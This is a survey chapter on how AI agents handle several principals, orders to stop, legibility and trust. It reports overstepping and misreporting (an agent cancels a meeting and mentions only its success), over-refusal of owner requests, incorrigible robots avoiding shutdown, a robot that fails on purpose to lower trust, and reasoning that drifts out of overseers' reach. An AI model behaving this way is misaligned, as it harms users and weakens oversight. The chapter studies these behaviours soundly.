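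A system message outranks a user's message, but it also comes first, carries a special role marker, and usually reads like a policy. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, separated these effects by sending the same sentences in different ways to 14 open-weight models. In one task, they had up to five sources each demand a different style of capitalisation for the same data field. They scored almost 1.9 million replies.

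When two conflicting instructions were in the same message, 72 to 95% of the replies that followed one of them followed the first. When they were in separate messages, only 23 to 63% did. When a company policy at the start of the system message conflicted with later instructions, every Qwen model followed the later instructions in most cases. The two gpt-oss models, which OpenAI had trained to follow the hierarchy, followed the policy in most cases (63% and 76%).

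In tasks that involved calling tools or writing files, a policy placed first did worse in the real system message than as a labelled message from the user, by 6 to 49 percentage points across all models. The system message also contains the tool descriptions, which may have drawn attention away from the policy. Either way, developers can't assume that a model will follow a rule just because it is in the system message.

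The models also seldom mentioned the conflict. Based on a keyword search, at most 2.9% of replies to a two-way conflict flagged it or hedged, so a user would rarely learn that the agent had dropped an instruction. None of these three studies included the best models of late 2026, which may do better.

### Several people with equal standing

Ranks don't help when the people giving the instructions are equals. Suppose three housemates share a robot that can spend Saturday on plan A or plan B, and each housemate rates both plans.

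| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| First housemate | 6 | 5 |
| Second housemate | 6 | 5 |
| Third housemate | 0 | 9 |
| Votes | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 12 | 19 |
| Lowest rating | 0 | 5 |

The robot should choose A if it follows the majority vote, but B if it adds up the ratings or prioritizes whoever would be worst off.

Suppose the robot adds up the ratings and the first housemate reports 20 for A instead of 6. The total for A rises to 26, and the robot switches to A. The first housemate gains 1 point from the lie, and the third loses 9 points. Limiting ratings to between 0 and 10 doesn't prevent this, because the first housemate can report 10 for A and 0 for B, and A then wins 16 to 14.

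A majority vote between two plans gives nobody a reason to lie, although it ignores how strongly the third housemate feels. With three or more plans, however, someone whose favourite can't win may do better by voting for their second choice. Gibbard's theorem, from social choice theory, shows that under any rule that allows at least three outcomes and leaves nothing to chance, either one person decides everything or people sometimes gain by basing their answers on what they expect others to say.

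*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies this problem in an assistance game where the robot has several principals, the people or organisations on whose behalf it acts. Each principal has a goal hidden from the robot, and the robot tries to maximise the sum of their rewards. Principals who know that the robot is learning from them may try to mislead it.

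But people have to give up more to mislead a robot through their actions than to write down a false number. In one version of the game, people first choose options for themselves, and the robot then acts for everyone based on those choices. Anyone who wants to mislead it has to accept a worse option while it watches. If a housemate loses 2 points a day by pretending and would gain 10 points once the robot takes over, they come out ahead only if the robot watches for fewer than five days.

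In a second paper with the same main title, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) call a game "collegial" if people earn a large enough share of the total reward through their own work. They show that people's work in such games reveals what they want. However, this protection weakens as the robot takes over more of the work, which is presumably what people want it to do.

### Language-model agents with several users

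Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, describe the agent's problem as choosing the action that maximises

w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ,

where Uᵢ measures how well the action serves person i, and wᵢ is the weight that person's interests receive. The action must also respect rules about who can overrule whom and who can see which information. Someone outside the model sets the weights.

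Researchers tested 26 models with simulated users in a workplace. In the first set of tasks, the agent had to carry out the users' requests that should stand. For example, a chief executive might order a halt to a project that an engineer wants to continue. GPT-5.6 Sol did this correctly in 94.2% of cases when the requests were compatible and 86.8% when they conflicted. Qwen3.5-397B's score fell from 92.4% to 82.0%.

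When the agent scheduled a meeting, everyone had equal weight. It had to find out when each person was free and settle on a time that suited them all, so it never had to decide whose inconvenience mattered more. The best model, GLM-5.3, succeeded 80.1% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded 69.4% of the time. Some weaker models announced an agreement after a participant had said they couldn't come. These failures come from poor record-keeping more than from poor judgment about fairness.

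A shared agent also has to keep some people's information from others. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.9 out of 100 for protecting restricted information but only 60.4 for helping people who were entitled to it. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 91.1 for protection and 84.1 for helping, and its protection score started at 99.7 and fell over ten rounds of conversation.

Yang and colleagues trace many of these problems to how developers train language models. Most training conversations have a single user. The usual chat format also has no separate roles for different people, so the agent must work out who is speaking from labels in the text.

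### Loyalty to someone outside the conversation

Sometimes the person talking to the agent isn't the person it works for. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) gives the example of an agent selling a used car. The owner is asking $15,000, would accept $12,000, and has told the agent to keep the lower figure secret. A buyer then asks for the lowest acceptable price. An agent trained to help whoever it is talking to may reveal the $12,000 figure.

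Li and Shi tested 13 models on tasks like this, with language models as judges. Nine models failed in fewer than a fifth of cases. Three failed in more than half, mostly by refusing things the owner was entitled to ask for, such as a summary of the owner's own notes. These three rarely leaked secrets, so a test that counted only leaks would have ranked them among the best.

Adding seven loyalty rules to the prompt kept Claude Sonnet's failure rate at 19.4%, but it didn't fix the models that refused too much. Li and Shi also trained smaller models to behave like a model that had been given the rules. With every method they tried, refusals rose when leaks fell, and vice versa. They argue that this trade-off is a structural limit, which may be too strong a claim, since GLM-5.3 scored 98.1 for privacy and 92.9 for usefulness in Yang and colleagues' workplace test. But the tasks differ, and a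 buyer who bargains hard may be more difficult to handle than a colleague who wants a salary figure.

An absent person may also have given the agent no instructions. Xie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CLASHBENCH*, gave agents requests that clashed with a task already in progress. In one case, Qwen3.8-Max had to book a room for a client meeting, but a team's regular meeting occupied the only suitable room. The agent cancelled the team's meeting, booked the room, and reported only that the booking had succeeded.

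Across 17 models, agents completed the new request and ruined the existing task in 44.5% of runs. In 31.9% of those cases, the final report mentioned neither the conflict nor what the agent had done about it. Telling agents to leave existing tasks alone made ruining them less common but didn't prevent it. Xie and colleagues designed every case to contain a conflict and let the agents act without asking for approval, so the rate in everyday use is probably much lower. These agents often behaved as if the absent person's weight in Yang and colleagues' formula were close to zero.

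### The off-switch game

An order can also conflict with what the agent thinks the person wants, most clearly when the order is to stop. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a robot whose only objective is to benefit a person, but which is uncertain whether a particular action would do so. The robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or press the off switch.

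Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise, and switching off is worth 0. Acting immediately is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. A person who always judges correctly allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so waiting for the person's decision is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 on average. The difference of 4 is the average loss the person prevents.

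This is an example of the value of information described in the previous section, because the robot learns from the person's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for a rational person to decide is never worse than acting, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out well or badly. The robot therefore has a reason to keep its off switch working, even though nobody programmed it to value the switch.

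Real people make mistakes. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability e, waiting is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e.

This falls below 2 once e exceeds 0.4, and the robot then does better by acting without permission. If it were 95% sure the action was good, acting would be worth 9 and waiting 9.5 − 10e, so it would wait only for someone who errs less than 5% of the time. When the possible gain and loss are equal, as here, the robot should wait exactly when the person is less likely to be wrong than the robot.

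How much the robot defers therefore depends on how much it trusts the person's judgment compared with its own. As robots become more capable and confident, they have less reason to defer to the same person. Sometimes this is what we want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the child switch it off.

In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty was accurate. A designer could exaggerate that uncertainty to make the robot defer more often, but doing so made it less helpful in the simulations.

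### Should robots obey?

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, extend this reasoning to a series of ordinary orders. A robot that always obeys can never do better than the orders it receives. They define the autonomy advantage as

E[reward from the robot's choice − reward from following the order].

Suppose a robot has an accurate model of the person and picks the best action given everything the orders have revealed so far. "Should Robots be Obedient?" proves that this robot's autonomy advantage, the extra reward it can expect compared with always obeying, is never negative, and is positive unless the person's orders are always right. In the paper's simulations, the robot disobeyed more as it learned, until it followed only the correct orders.

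The argument for obedience is that the robot's model of human preferences will almost certainly be inaccurate. A kitchen robot, for example, might consider speed and cost but not noise. Late at night, a cook who doesn't want to wake the baby tells it to chop the onions by hand instead of using the food processor. Chopping by hand is slower and no cheaper, so no preference in the robot's model could explain the order. The robot concludes that the cook has made a mistake and uses the food processor anyway.

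Milli and colleagues found that a robot can do worse than one that always obeys if its model leaves out something the person cares about. Including irrelevant considerations does much less harm, because the robot is more obedient at first and still learns the person's preferences in the end. Designers who are unsure what people care about should therefore include too many considerations rather than too few.

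A robot can also test its own model by obeying for an initial period and checking whether the model can explain each order taken by itself. If there are many orders it can't explain, the model is probably missing something, and the robot should keep obeying. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that for now designers should err on the side of obedience.

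Carey (2017) replies in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that this isn't safe enough, because the error may be in the part of the program that is supposed to make the robot defer. (CIRL is another name for assistance games.) In Carey's example, there is a 10% chance that a programming mistake has reversed a sign, so that the robot counts a certain harm as a benefit. The harm arises in half of all situations and causes a loss of 50, so the average loss is 5% of 50, or 2.5. The most the person can gain is 2, so no series of orders can make the robot worth using.

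An off switch doesn't help if the faulty robot decides whether to respond to it, because the robot is confident that the person is wrong. If a separate piece of code forces the robot to shut down, the person's expected result is positive again, at 0.9. But the faulty robot may avoid situations in which the switch works. A reward for shutting down can make the robot shut down when it should be working. Carey also tried making the robot indifferent to the switch, but a tiny benefit from avoiding the switch was enough to undo the indifference.

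*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) sums up the dispute as whether such disobedience is a feature or a bug. The two sides agree on the mathematics, since Milli and colleagues' guarantee requires a correct model and Carey's example has an incorrect one. The answer depends on how often robots are wrong in ways their designers didn't foresee, and how much harm those errors do. If the harm in Carey's example were 20 instead of 50, the robot would be worth using even without an off switch, with an average result of up to 0.45. The case for obedience is therefore strongest where a rare error could be disastrous.

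How the robot disobeys also matters. If it wrongly refuses to start a task, the person can usually do the task another way, but if it wrongly carries on after an order to stop, they may not get another chance. In *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) argue that a machine that does everything it is asked may be unsafe. They add that machines are sometimes wrong too, so people should not have to accept every refusal.

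### When each side knows something the other doesn't

Even a person with perfect judgment may lack information. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that helps someone delete files. The person's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only the person knows which. The agent has code that works on only one version, and only the agent knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

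| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 (crash) |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 (harmless failure) | +5 |

If the agent always waits for permission, the person's best plan is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which gives an average result of (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1. The pair can raise the average to (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75 if the agent waits only when it has the riskier code. When it has the code for version 1.0, it runs it without asking, since the worst outcome is a harmless failure. Under the best joint plan, the agent therefore acts without permission half the time, even though the person is rational and both want the same thing.

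If the agent could tell the person which code it had, the person would make the right choice every time, and the average would be 2. Garber and colleagues prove that if either side can pass on everything it has observed, the other can safely make the decision alone. More communication or information never lowers the best achievable result, but adding a limited channel between the two, or giving the person more information, can make the agent wait less often under the best plan.

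Guarantees of obedience need strong assumptions. *Human Control* (2023) proves that an agent in an assistance game will respect shutdown requests under four conditions, including that the agent knows everything the person has observed and that the person never asks it to shut down needlessly.

A corrigible agent lets people correct it or switch it off. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward function can meet five standard criteria for corrigibility in every problem of a broad class. It therefore proposes several reward functions in strict order of priority, so that the agent considers its task only after meeting the safety requirements. This resembles an instruction hierarchy, and it has the drawback that Milli and colleagues identified, because the agent obeys even when the person is mistaken.

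### Who decides how much each person counts?

None of these methods provides a justified way to weigh people against each other. Zhang and colleagues assigned their ranks at random, because they were testing only whether models can follow a ranking. Yang and colleagues fixed their weights in advance and left more general ways of combining preferences to future work. Fickinger and colleagues add up people's rewards, which assumes that the rewards are on the same scale.

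Suppose the first two housemates each have a weight of 1 and the third has a weight of w. Plan A then scores 12 and plan B scores 10 + 9w, so the robot chooses B if w is greater than 2/9. It therefore chooses B when all three weights are equal, but equal weights mean little unless a rating of 6 means the same for everyone. One common solution is to rescale the ratings so that each person's favourite plan gets 1 and their least favourite gets 0. With equal weights, plan A then scores 2 and plan B scores 1, so the robot chooses A instead.

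A robot can't determine the scale of each housemate's values by watching their choices either. In the noisy-rationality model from the section on assistance games, choices depend only on β times Q, a person's reliability multiplied by the value they place on an option. Someone who cares twice as much about everything therefore behaves exactly like someone who chooses twice as reliably. If the robot assumes the same β for everyone, it will give too much weight to careful people and too little to careless ones.

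The off-switch result doesn't extend to groups in any simple way. It works because the robot can infer from the person's decision whether the action is good by the measure the robot is trying to maximise. If the third housemate presses the switch to stop plan A, the robot learns only that A is bad for the third housemate. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left the case of a second person to future work. A similar difficulty, discussed in a later section, arises when one person's earlier and later wishes conflict.

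For now, whoever sets up the agent decides how much weight each person gets. Yang and colleagues warn that ranking people by seniority can reinforce existing power inequalities. They recommend that an agent use explicit rules, such as ownership or consent, to decide who has authority, and that users be able to challenge its decisions. Such rules could establish who owns the robot, but if the housemates own it jointly, they would still have to choose between a vote and a total.

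## How can an agent make its actions and intentions clear to people?

The last three sections covered how an agent learns from a person's moves, answers and orders. People also need information from the agent, because without knowing what it is doing, they can't divide the work with it, correct it or stop it in time.

### What the person needs to know

Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication*, list five things that a language-model agent has to tell its user:

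- **What it can do.** ChatGPT once drew a chart from simulated data instead of the real dataset. It could browse the web, but the tool that ran its code had no internet access, and a user could hardly have guessed this.
- **What it is about to do.** An agent that tidies a server may delete old files that the owner had meant to review first.
- **What it is doing now.** An agent that can't find some data on a website may start drafting a freedom-of-information request.
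- **What else it has changed.** An agent that books a flight may also sign the user up for a credit card to get a better price.
- **Whether it reached the goal.** Checking a 100-page literature review can take the user a long time.

The room-booking agent in the previous section failed on the fourth point, because it never mentioned the meeting it had cancelled.

Creating common ground takes more than sending the information. Bansal and colleagues draw on the psychologists Clark and Brennan, who describe conversation as a series of offers and acceptances. One person says something, and the other shows they have understood it, often with only a nod. An agent and its user have fewer such signals, so each can easily assume a shared understanding that doesn't exist.

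The list comes from earlier research and experience building agents, and most of its examples are hypothetical. A designer can't tell from it which of the five needs matters most.

### Motion that gives away the goal

A robot can communicate through the way it moves. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes predictable motion, which is what an observer would expect if they already knew the robot's goal, from legible motion, which lets an observer who doesn't know the goal work it out early. The two can conflict, because the most efficient path to one cup, though predictable, may start out much like the path to another.

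Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, turn legibility into a score that a robot can maximise. They assume that the observer expects efficient movement and judges each possible goal G by how well the path so far fits it:

P(G | path so far) ∝ P(G) · exp(−C − V(Q, G)) / exp(−V(S, G)).

S is where the robot's hand started, Q is where it is now, and C is the cost of the path between them. V is the lowest possible cost of getting from a point to the goal. A goal is likely if the robot's path so far has been an efficient way to reach it. This closely resembles the noisy-rationality model from the section on assistance games, except that here the person infers the robot's goal.

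The legibility of a whole path is the average probability that the observer gives to the true goal G*:

legibility = ∫ P(G* | path up to t) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt.

The weight f(t), for example the time remaining, is larger early in the movement because an early hint is more useful than a late one.

Suppose a robot is reaching for the right-hand one of two cups. The cups are equally far ahead of its hand, one unit to the left and one unit to the right. The observer at first considers both equally likely to be the target, and V is half the squared distance to a cup. The formula then reduces to odds of e^(2x) in favour of the right cup, where x is how far right the hand has moved. The table compares a direct path with one that swings out to the right and comes back at the end.

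| | A quarter of the way | Halfway | Three quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct path, units to the right | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Observer's belief in the right cup | 62% | 73% | 82% |
| Exaggerated path, units to the right | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Observer's belief in the right cup | 82% | 92% | 92% |

With weights of 3, 2 and 1 for the three moments, the direct path scores 0.69 and the exaggerated one 0.87. The observer is 82% confident about which cup the robot wants after a quarter of the exaggerated movement, so they can reach for the other cup much sooner. Exaggeration doesn't always help. If the robot wanted a third cup between these two, the direct path would be the most legible.

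### How much exaggeration helps

In the example, the observer's belief keeps rising as the hand moves further right, so a robot that maximised the score would swing its arm out without limit. A real observer would eventually decide that the robot was broken. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore limited how inefficient the path could be and tested seven versions, from a direct path to a very wide curve. They analysed answers from 297 people, each of whom watched one slow video of a dot moving towards one of two targets and stopped it once they felt sure which target it was heading for.

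Moderately exaggerating the robot's movement helped people name the right target earlier, but beyond a certain point, exaggerating it more didn't help further. With the widest curve, people guessed either at once or at the very end. Dragan and Srinivasa suspected that the middle of the movement was confusing, so they showed 90 more people only the first half. These people were less confident with the widest curve than with the moderate one, and more of them thought the robot was heading for neither target.

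Recognising a robot's goal sooner doesn't necessarily help people finish a task sooner. In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (2015), Dragan, Bauman and colleagues had 18 people prepare tea orders with a real robot. The robot fetched a coloured cup, and the person had to work out which one it was reaching for and gather the matching ingredients. In the ambiguous case, people identified the cup in 33% less time with legible motion than with predictable motion, but the total time to complete the order didn't differ significantly. Some people started earlier but looked back at the robot to check their guess. An early hint may need later confirmation, but the legibility score gives little weight to the later part of the motion.

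The score also assumes an observer who sees everything. Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa (2016), in *Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization*, point out that real people watch from one place, and a swing to the right may be hard to see from the side. Robots that help a person steer, however, have no goal of their own to reveal. In *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026), such a robot moves in a way that shows its guess about the person's goal, and takes more or less control to show how sure it is. The person can then correct a wrong guess before the robot has acted on it for long.

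### Acting at a pace people can follow

A person learns little from even a clear movement if it is over before they can react. In *Temporal Alignment Impacts Human–AI Collaboration in a Cooperative Task*, Roessling, McDonald and Gonzalez (2026) tested the effect of an agent's pace in Overcooked. They trained one policy by self-play and ran it at two speeds. In the first study, it acted on every frame of the game. In the second, it waited between actions for intervals taken from recordings of human players. The final samples were 91 people who played with the fast agent, 85 with the slowed one, and 62 pairs of people without an agent. Everyone played 20 rounds.

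With the fast agent, mixed teams delivered only 13% as many soups as the better of the two unmixed teams (pairs of people and pairs of agents). With the slowed agent, they delivered 75% as many, still significantly fewer than either unmixed team. These percentages overstate the improvement, because slowing the agent also removed the advantage that pairs of agents had over pairs of people, which lowered the standard for comparison.

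The division of work is stronger evidence that pace matters. People paired with the fast agent did more of every kind of work than it did, including adding onions, plating and serving. When the agent was slowed, it concentrated on the onions while people did more of the plating and serving. Perhaps people could now see which job the agent had taken and do the rest. Roessling and colleagues mention another explanation. The policy had trained only with partners that acted as often as it did, so a much slower person was unlike any partner in its training. Testing an agent trained with partners of many speeds would help separate the two explanations. The private habits of self-play agents, described earlier, may also explain some of the remaining gap.

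### Unwritten rules at work

Outside games, an agent has no complete list of rules for when to speak and to whom. In *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, Qadri, Denton and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that joined more than 20 teams at a large technology company over five months. It read team chats and documents and could file bugs, schedule meetings and message people without being asked. The researchers interviewed 17 people from 11 of the teams.

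The agent broke a number of rules that nobody had written down:

- **Old notes are not decisions.** It cited outdated or speculative documents as if they were current. It also marked differences between versions as errors, and one morning its comments took many of a team's developers away from their work.
- **Access is not permission to share.** A participant told colleagues that a poster was going well, and the agent posted a link to the unfinished draft.
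- **Executives don't fix bugs.** It tagged a vice president in 16 engineering bugs.
- **Jokes are not complaints.** It took a sarcastic remark seriously and privately criticised the writer's tone.
- **Disagreement is not always conflict.** It interrupted ordinary debates to suggest a meeting, which left people with the awkward task of declining a meeting with a colleague that neither had wanted.

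The agent's emoji reactions also caused trouble. People in these teams used an emoji to show that they had seen a problem or dealt with it. When the agent reacted to a call for help, colleagues assumed that someone was handling the problem, and the person who had asked got no help. The agent had used a signal from the team's common ground without making the commitment that the team took it to imply.

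Some of the agent's interventions worked well. It persuaded two people who were filling a 1,500-person channel to move to a side thread, and it found a design document that had been lost in a chat for a month. These tasks mostly required counting messages or searching text, whereas many of the tasks it failed at required knowing what a message meant to the people involved.

To protect privacy, the developers stopped the agent from using one-to-one conversations in the group chat. Some participants then found it less useful, because a good project manager acts on things heard in private without repeating them. Others worried about being watched, and some moved sensitive discussions to chats without the agent. Qadri and colleagues rely on what people remembered and felt, at a company whose staff are unusually willing to try new technology. The interviews show how such an agent can go wrong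 but not how often. Studying the agent's roughly 11,000 responses might help to establish that.

### Private codes

Agents that train together can develop codes that only they can interpret. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) describes agents that get almost perfect results on a task using codes that people can make little sense of. A person working with two such agents would see them cooperate without knowing what their messages meant.

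One remedy is to tie the agent's code to human words. In *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language* (2016), one agent sent a symbol to tell another which of two images it meant. The sender also had to label images with their ordinary names, which encouraged it to use the same names in the game. Another remedy is to keep an invented code but make it easier to learn. In *Interpretable Learned Emergent Communication for Human-Agent Teams* (2022), Karten, Tucker and colleagues found that people learned a code faster and better when its symbols were built around prototypes, or typical cases, than when they were arbitrary.

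Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, found that even agents that had first learned natural language could move away from it quickly once training rewarded only success at the task, a problem called language drift. *Towards More Human-like AI Communication* (2023), a review, describes three forms of it. In structural drift, the sentences stop being well formed. In semantic drift, they stop matching what they are supposed to describe. In pragmatic drift, speaker and listener adapt to each other until a person would interpret the message differently from how the speaker intends it.

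Suppose two kitchen agents have learned that "there is a plate on the counter" means "serve the soup now". The sentence is good English and true, but a human cook who hears it won't know to serve the soup. The Hanabi agents that hinted "blue" to mean "play your leftmost card" similarly used a true statement to convey something its words don't mean.

Tying messages to human language therefore solves only part of the problem. Lee and colleagues got the best results by rewarding agents both for likely English and for sentences that fit a picture. Those two checks address the first two kinds of drift, but the sentence about the plate would pass both. In *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) copy an agent, train the copy on the task, have the original imitate samples of the copy's messages, and repeat. This reduced drift and improved task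 scores, but an agent that learns only from other agents still cannot find out how a person would read its messages.

Agents can use language that people can read without getting worse at their task. In *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Toquebiau, Jun and colleagues (2025) trained agents to describe their observations in a language defined by people. These agents did better than agents that invented their own codes and cooperated better with new partners.

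Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, are more pessimistic about language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. When training rewards only the final answer, nothing keeps the reasoning readable. They trained three small models on school mathematics, then showed other models part of the reasoning, without the question, and had them guess the answer. For two of the models, reinforcement learning made the reasoning harder to follow than training on worked examples did. The third could already do much of the task and showed almost no difference. For the first two, models from separate training runs also had a harder time following each other's reasoning, so even a closely related model may interpret an agent's reasoning poorly.

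Sullivan and Koller also prove that any fixed limit on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach. Their measure includes drift in the answers as well as the reasoning, so the theorem doesn't show that clear reasoning lowers performance. The best possible policy always gives the single most likely answer, and by their measure that alone counts as unlimited drift, even if the reasoning is plain. The theorem doesn't establish how much reward a readable model would lose in practice, and they had not yet tested this.

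Agents may also stop using words with each other. Some systems now pass a model's internal states directly from one agent to the next. This carries more information, but *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) notes that people observing the exchange cannot read it. Such agents would need to produce a separate report for people, and someone would have to check that the report matched what the agents had passed on.

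### When to speak and how much to say

In principle, an agent could decide when to speak the same way it decides when to ask, by weighing the expected benefit against the interruption. But it must then estimate what the person already knows and what they would do without the message. Bansal and colleagues suggest asking permission before costly or irreversible actions and giving more detail about steps that would surprise the user. The workplace agent's comments on documents show how this can fail. It reported differences that it took for errors but that the documents' writers saw as newer versions.

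The burden a message places on the user also depends on the agent's other messages. Bansal and colleagues imagine an agent that runs someone's social media accounts and announces every draft and schedule change. The user misses the one notice that matters, about a post now due to appear during a sensitive event. If a person reads ten notices a day, picked more or less at random, and the agent sends 40, an important one has a 25% chance of being read. Each extra notice may look harmless, so an agent that weighs them one at a time will send too many. How much detail to give is also unsettled, partly because the right amount changes as the person gets to know the agent.

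Checking that the person has understood may be the hardest part. The video test of legible motion does this directly by asking people where the robot is going, but it works only when there are a few possible goals. Guesses by other language models are easy to collect, but a model may follow reasoning that a person can't. Approval of a plan is weak evidence of understanding, since a busy user can approve it without reading it.

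Users can also have difficulty seeing what an agent has learned from their instructions. One participant in the workplace study described telling the agent to respond less often. It replied "Sure", but the participant had no way to see what, if anything, had changed in its memory. ChatGPT lets users view and delete facts it has stored about them. But an agent can still apply a correct fact in the wrong situations, and the user will find that out only by watching what it does.

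## How can an agent estimate a person's trust and act on it?

People decide how much to trust an agent largely by watching what it does, and their trust affects what they let it do next. An agent that can estimate this trust can plan around it, for example by doing easy jobs before risky ones, but it can also use the estimate to manipulate people.

*Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm that clears a table with a person. The table holds three sealed water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass. At each step the robot reaches for one object, and the person either lets the robot proceed or steps in and moves the object themselves. The team's reward depends on the object and the outcome.

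| | Bottle | Can | Glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Robot fails | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| Person steps in | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### Trust as a hidden number

Chen and colleagues represent trust as a number θ between 1 and 7 that the robot can't observe. The problem is therefore a POMDP, which they call the trust-POMDP. Its state consists of θ and the objects still on the table. After each step, trust changes according to the outcome e:

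θ′ ~ N(αₑθ + βₑ, σₑ).

The new trust θ′ comes from a normal distribution with mean αₑθ + βₑ and standard deviation σₑ. Each kind of outcome e, such as a success with the can or an intervention at the glass, has its own α, β and σ.

Trust matters because it affects p, the person's estimate of the chance that the robot will succeed with a particular object. Letting the robot take the glass is worth 3p − 9(1 − p) = 12p − 9 on average, while stepping in is worth 0, so the person should let it proceed only if p is above 75%. For the can, the average is 6p − 4, so p has to be above 67%. For a bottle, the average is p, so the person never has a reason to step in.

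The model assumes that people follow these thresholds only roughly. If v is the average reward from letting the robot proceed, they do so with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵛ), a version of the noisy-rationality rule from the section on assistance games. The robot can then learn about trust from the person's action a:

new b(θ′) ∝ Σ P(θ′ | θ, e) · P(a | θ, object) · b(θ),

where the sum runs over the possible old values of θ. The robot gives more weight to the levels of trust that make the person's action likely, then adjusts them all for the outcome.

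Suppose a doubtful person thinks the robot has a 60% chance of succeeding with any object, and a trusting person thinks it has a 90% chance. The table shows how often each person lets the robot proceed.

| | Bottle | Can | Glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubtful person | 65% | 40% | 14% |
| Trusting person | 71% | 80% | 86% |

If the robot considers both types equally likely and the person lets it take a bottle, its belief that they are trusting rises only to 52%. Permission to take the can would raise it to 67%, and permission to take the glass to 86%. The robot therefore learns little about the person's trust from being allowed to take a bottle, but taking bottles is a low-risk way to build that trust.

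Suppose a few successes would make the doubtful person trusting. If the robot never fails, leaving the glass until last raises the glass's average reward from 0.4 to 2.6. Moving a bottle early instead of late lowers its average reward only from 0.71 to 0.65. The robot should therefore start with the bottles.

### Experiments with the table-clearing robot

To fit the model, Chen and colleagues showed 222 people videos of the robot. After each object, people answered four questions about their trust, such as how much they could count on the robot to do its job. Trust rose after successes, fell after failures, and stayed level or fell slightly when people stepped in. People who trusted the robot more also lost more trust when it failed.

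A model in which trust affects people's choices fitted the data slightly better than one in which it doesn't (log-likelihoods of −153.4 and −156.4, where higher is better). But the first model has at least three more adjustable parameters, so the fit alone is weak evidence that trust affects choices.

The next two experiments, in which the robot always succeeded, are more convincing. In one, 201 people watched videos online, and in the other, 20 people worked with a real robot. For about half of each group, the robot used the trust-POMDP, moving the bottles first and the glass last. For the others, it ignored trust and started with the glass.

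In the online experiment, people working with the trust-POMDP robot stepped in 54% less often for the can and 31% less often for the glass. In the experiment with the real robot, they never stepped in for the can and stepped in 71% less often for the glass. The teams' total reward was significantly higher in both experiments.

However, Chen and colleagues didn't test a robot that always moved the safest objects first, which might have done just as well. The experiments show that the order matters, but not how much the robot gains from estimating each person's trust.

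### Failing on purpose

Chen and colleagues also used the fitted model to work out what the robot should do if it dropped the glass 90% of the time. Letting it try would then be worth −7.8 on average (0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 9), so the person should step in. The researchers let the robot fail on purpose and cut the reward for a bottle to 0.3.

The best policy Chen and colleagues found starts with the can, as a test of trust. If the person steps in, the robot infers that their trust is already low and doesn't fail on purpose. If the person lets it proceed, it deliberately fails with the bottles, and the person is then likely to step in when it reaches for the glass. Over 10,000 simulated runs, this policy earned −1.36 on average, compared with −1.65 for one that maximised trust. Chen and colleagues didn't test the policy with people.

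The small reward for bottles makes this policy more attractive. A deliberate failure reduces the reward by 0.3, so it raises the expected total reward if it makes the person about 4 percentage points less likely to let the robot try the glass than a success would. With the original reward of 1, the difference would have to be about 13 points.

Is this deception acceptable? It gives the person a more accurate view of how likely the robot is to handle the glass safely, and it makes the glass more likely to survive. But it also leads them to believe, falsely, that the robot is bad at moving bottles. The model assumes that people don't expect the robot to deceive them. Once they know that it sometimes fails on purpose, they can no longer tell whether it dropped a bottle by accident or to lower their trust. People could agree to such demonstrations in advance, as they do to safety drills, but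 the person in this example hasn't been asked.

The deception is also unnecessary if the robot can communicate. In the model, it can't speak and has to attempt every object, so it can't leave the glass for the person. If it could say that it will probably drop the glass, and the person believed it, they would take the glass themselves. The robot could then move all three bottles properly and earn up to 0.9 more.

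### When the planner learns to manipulate

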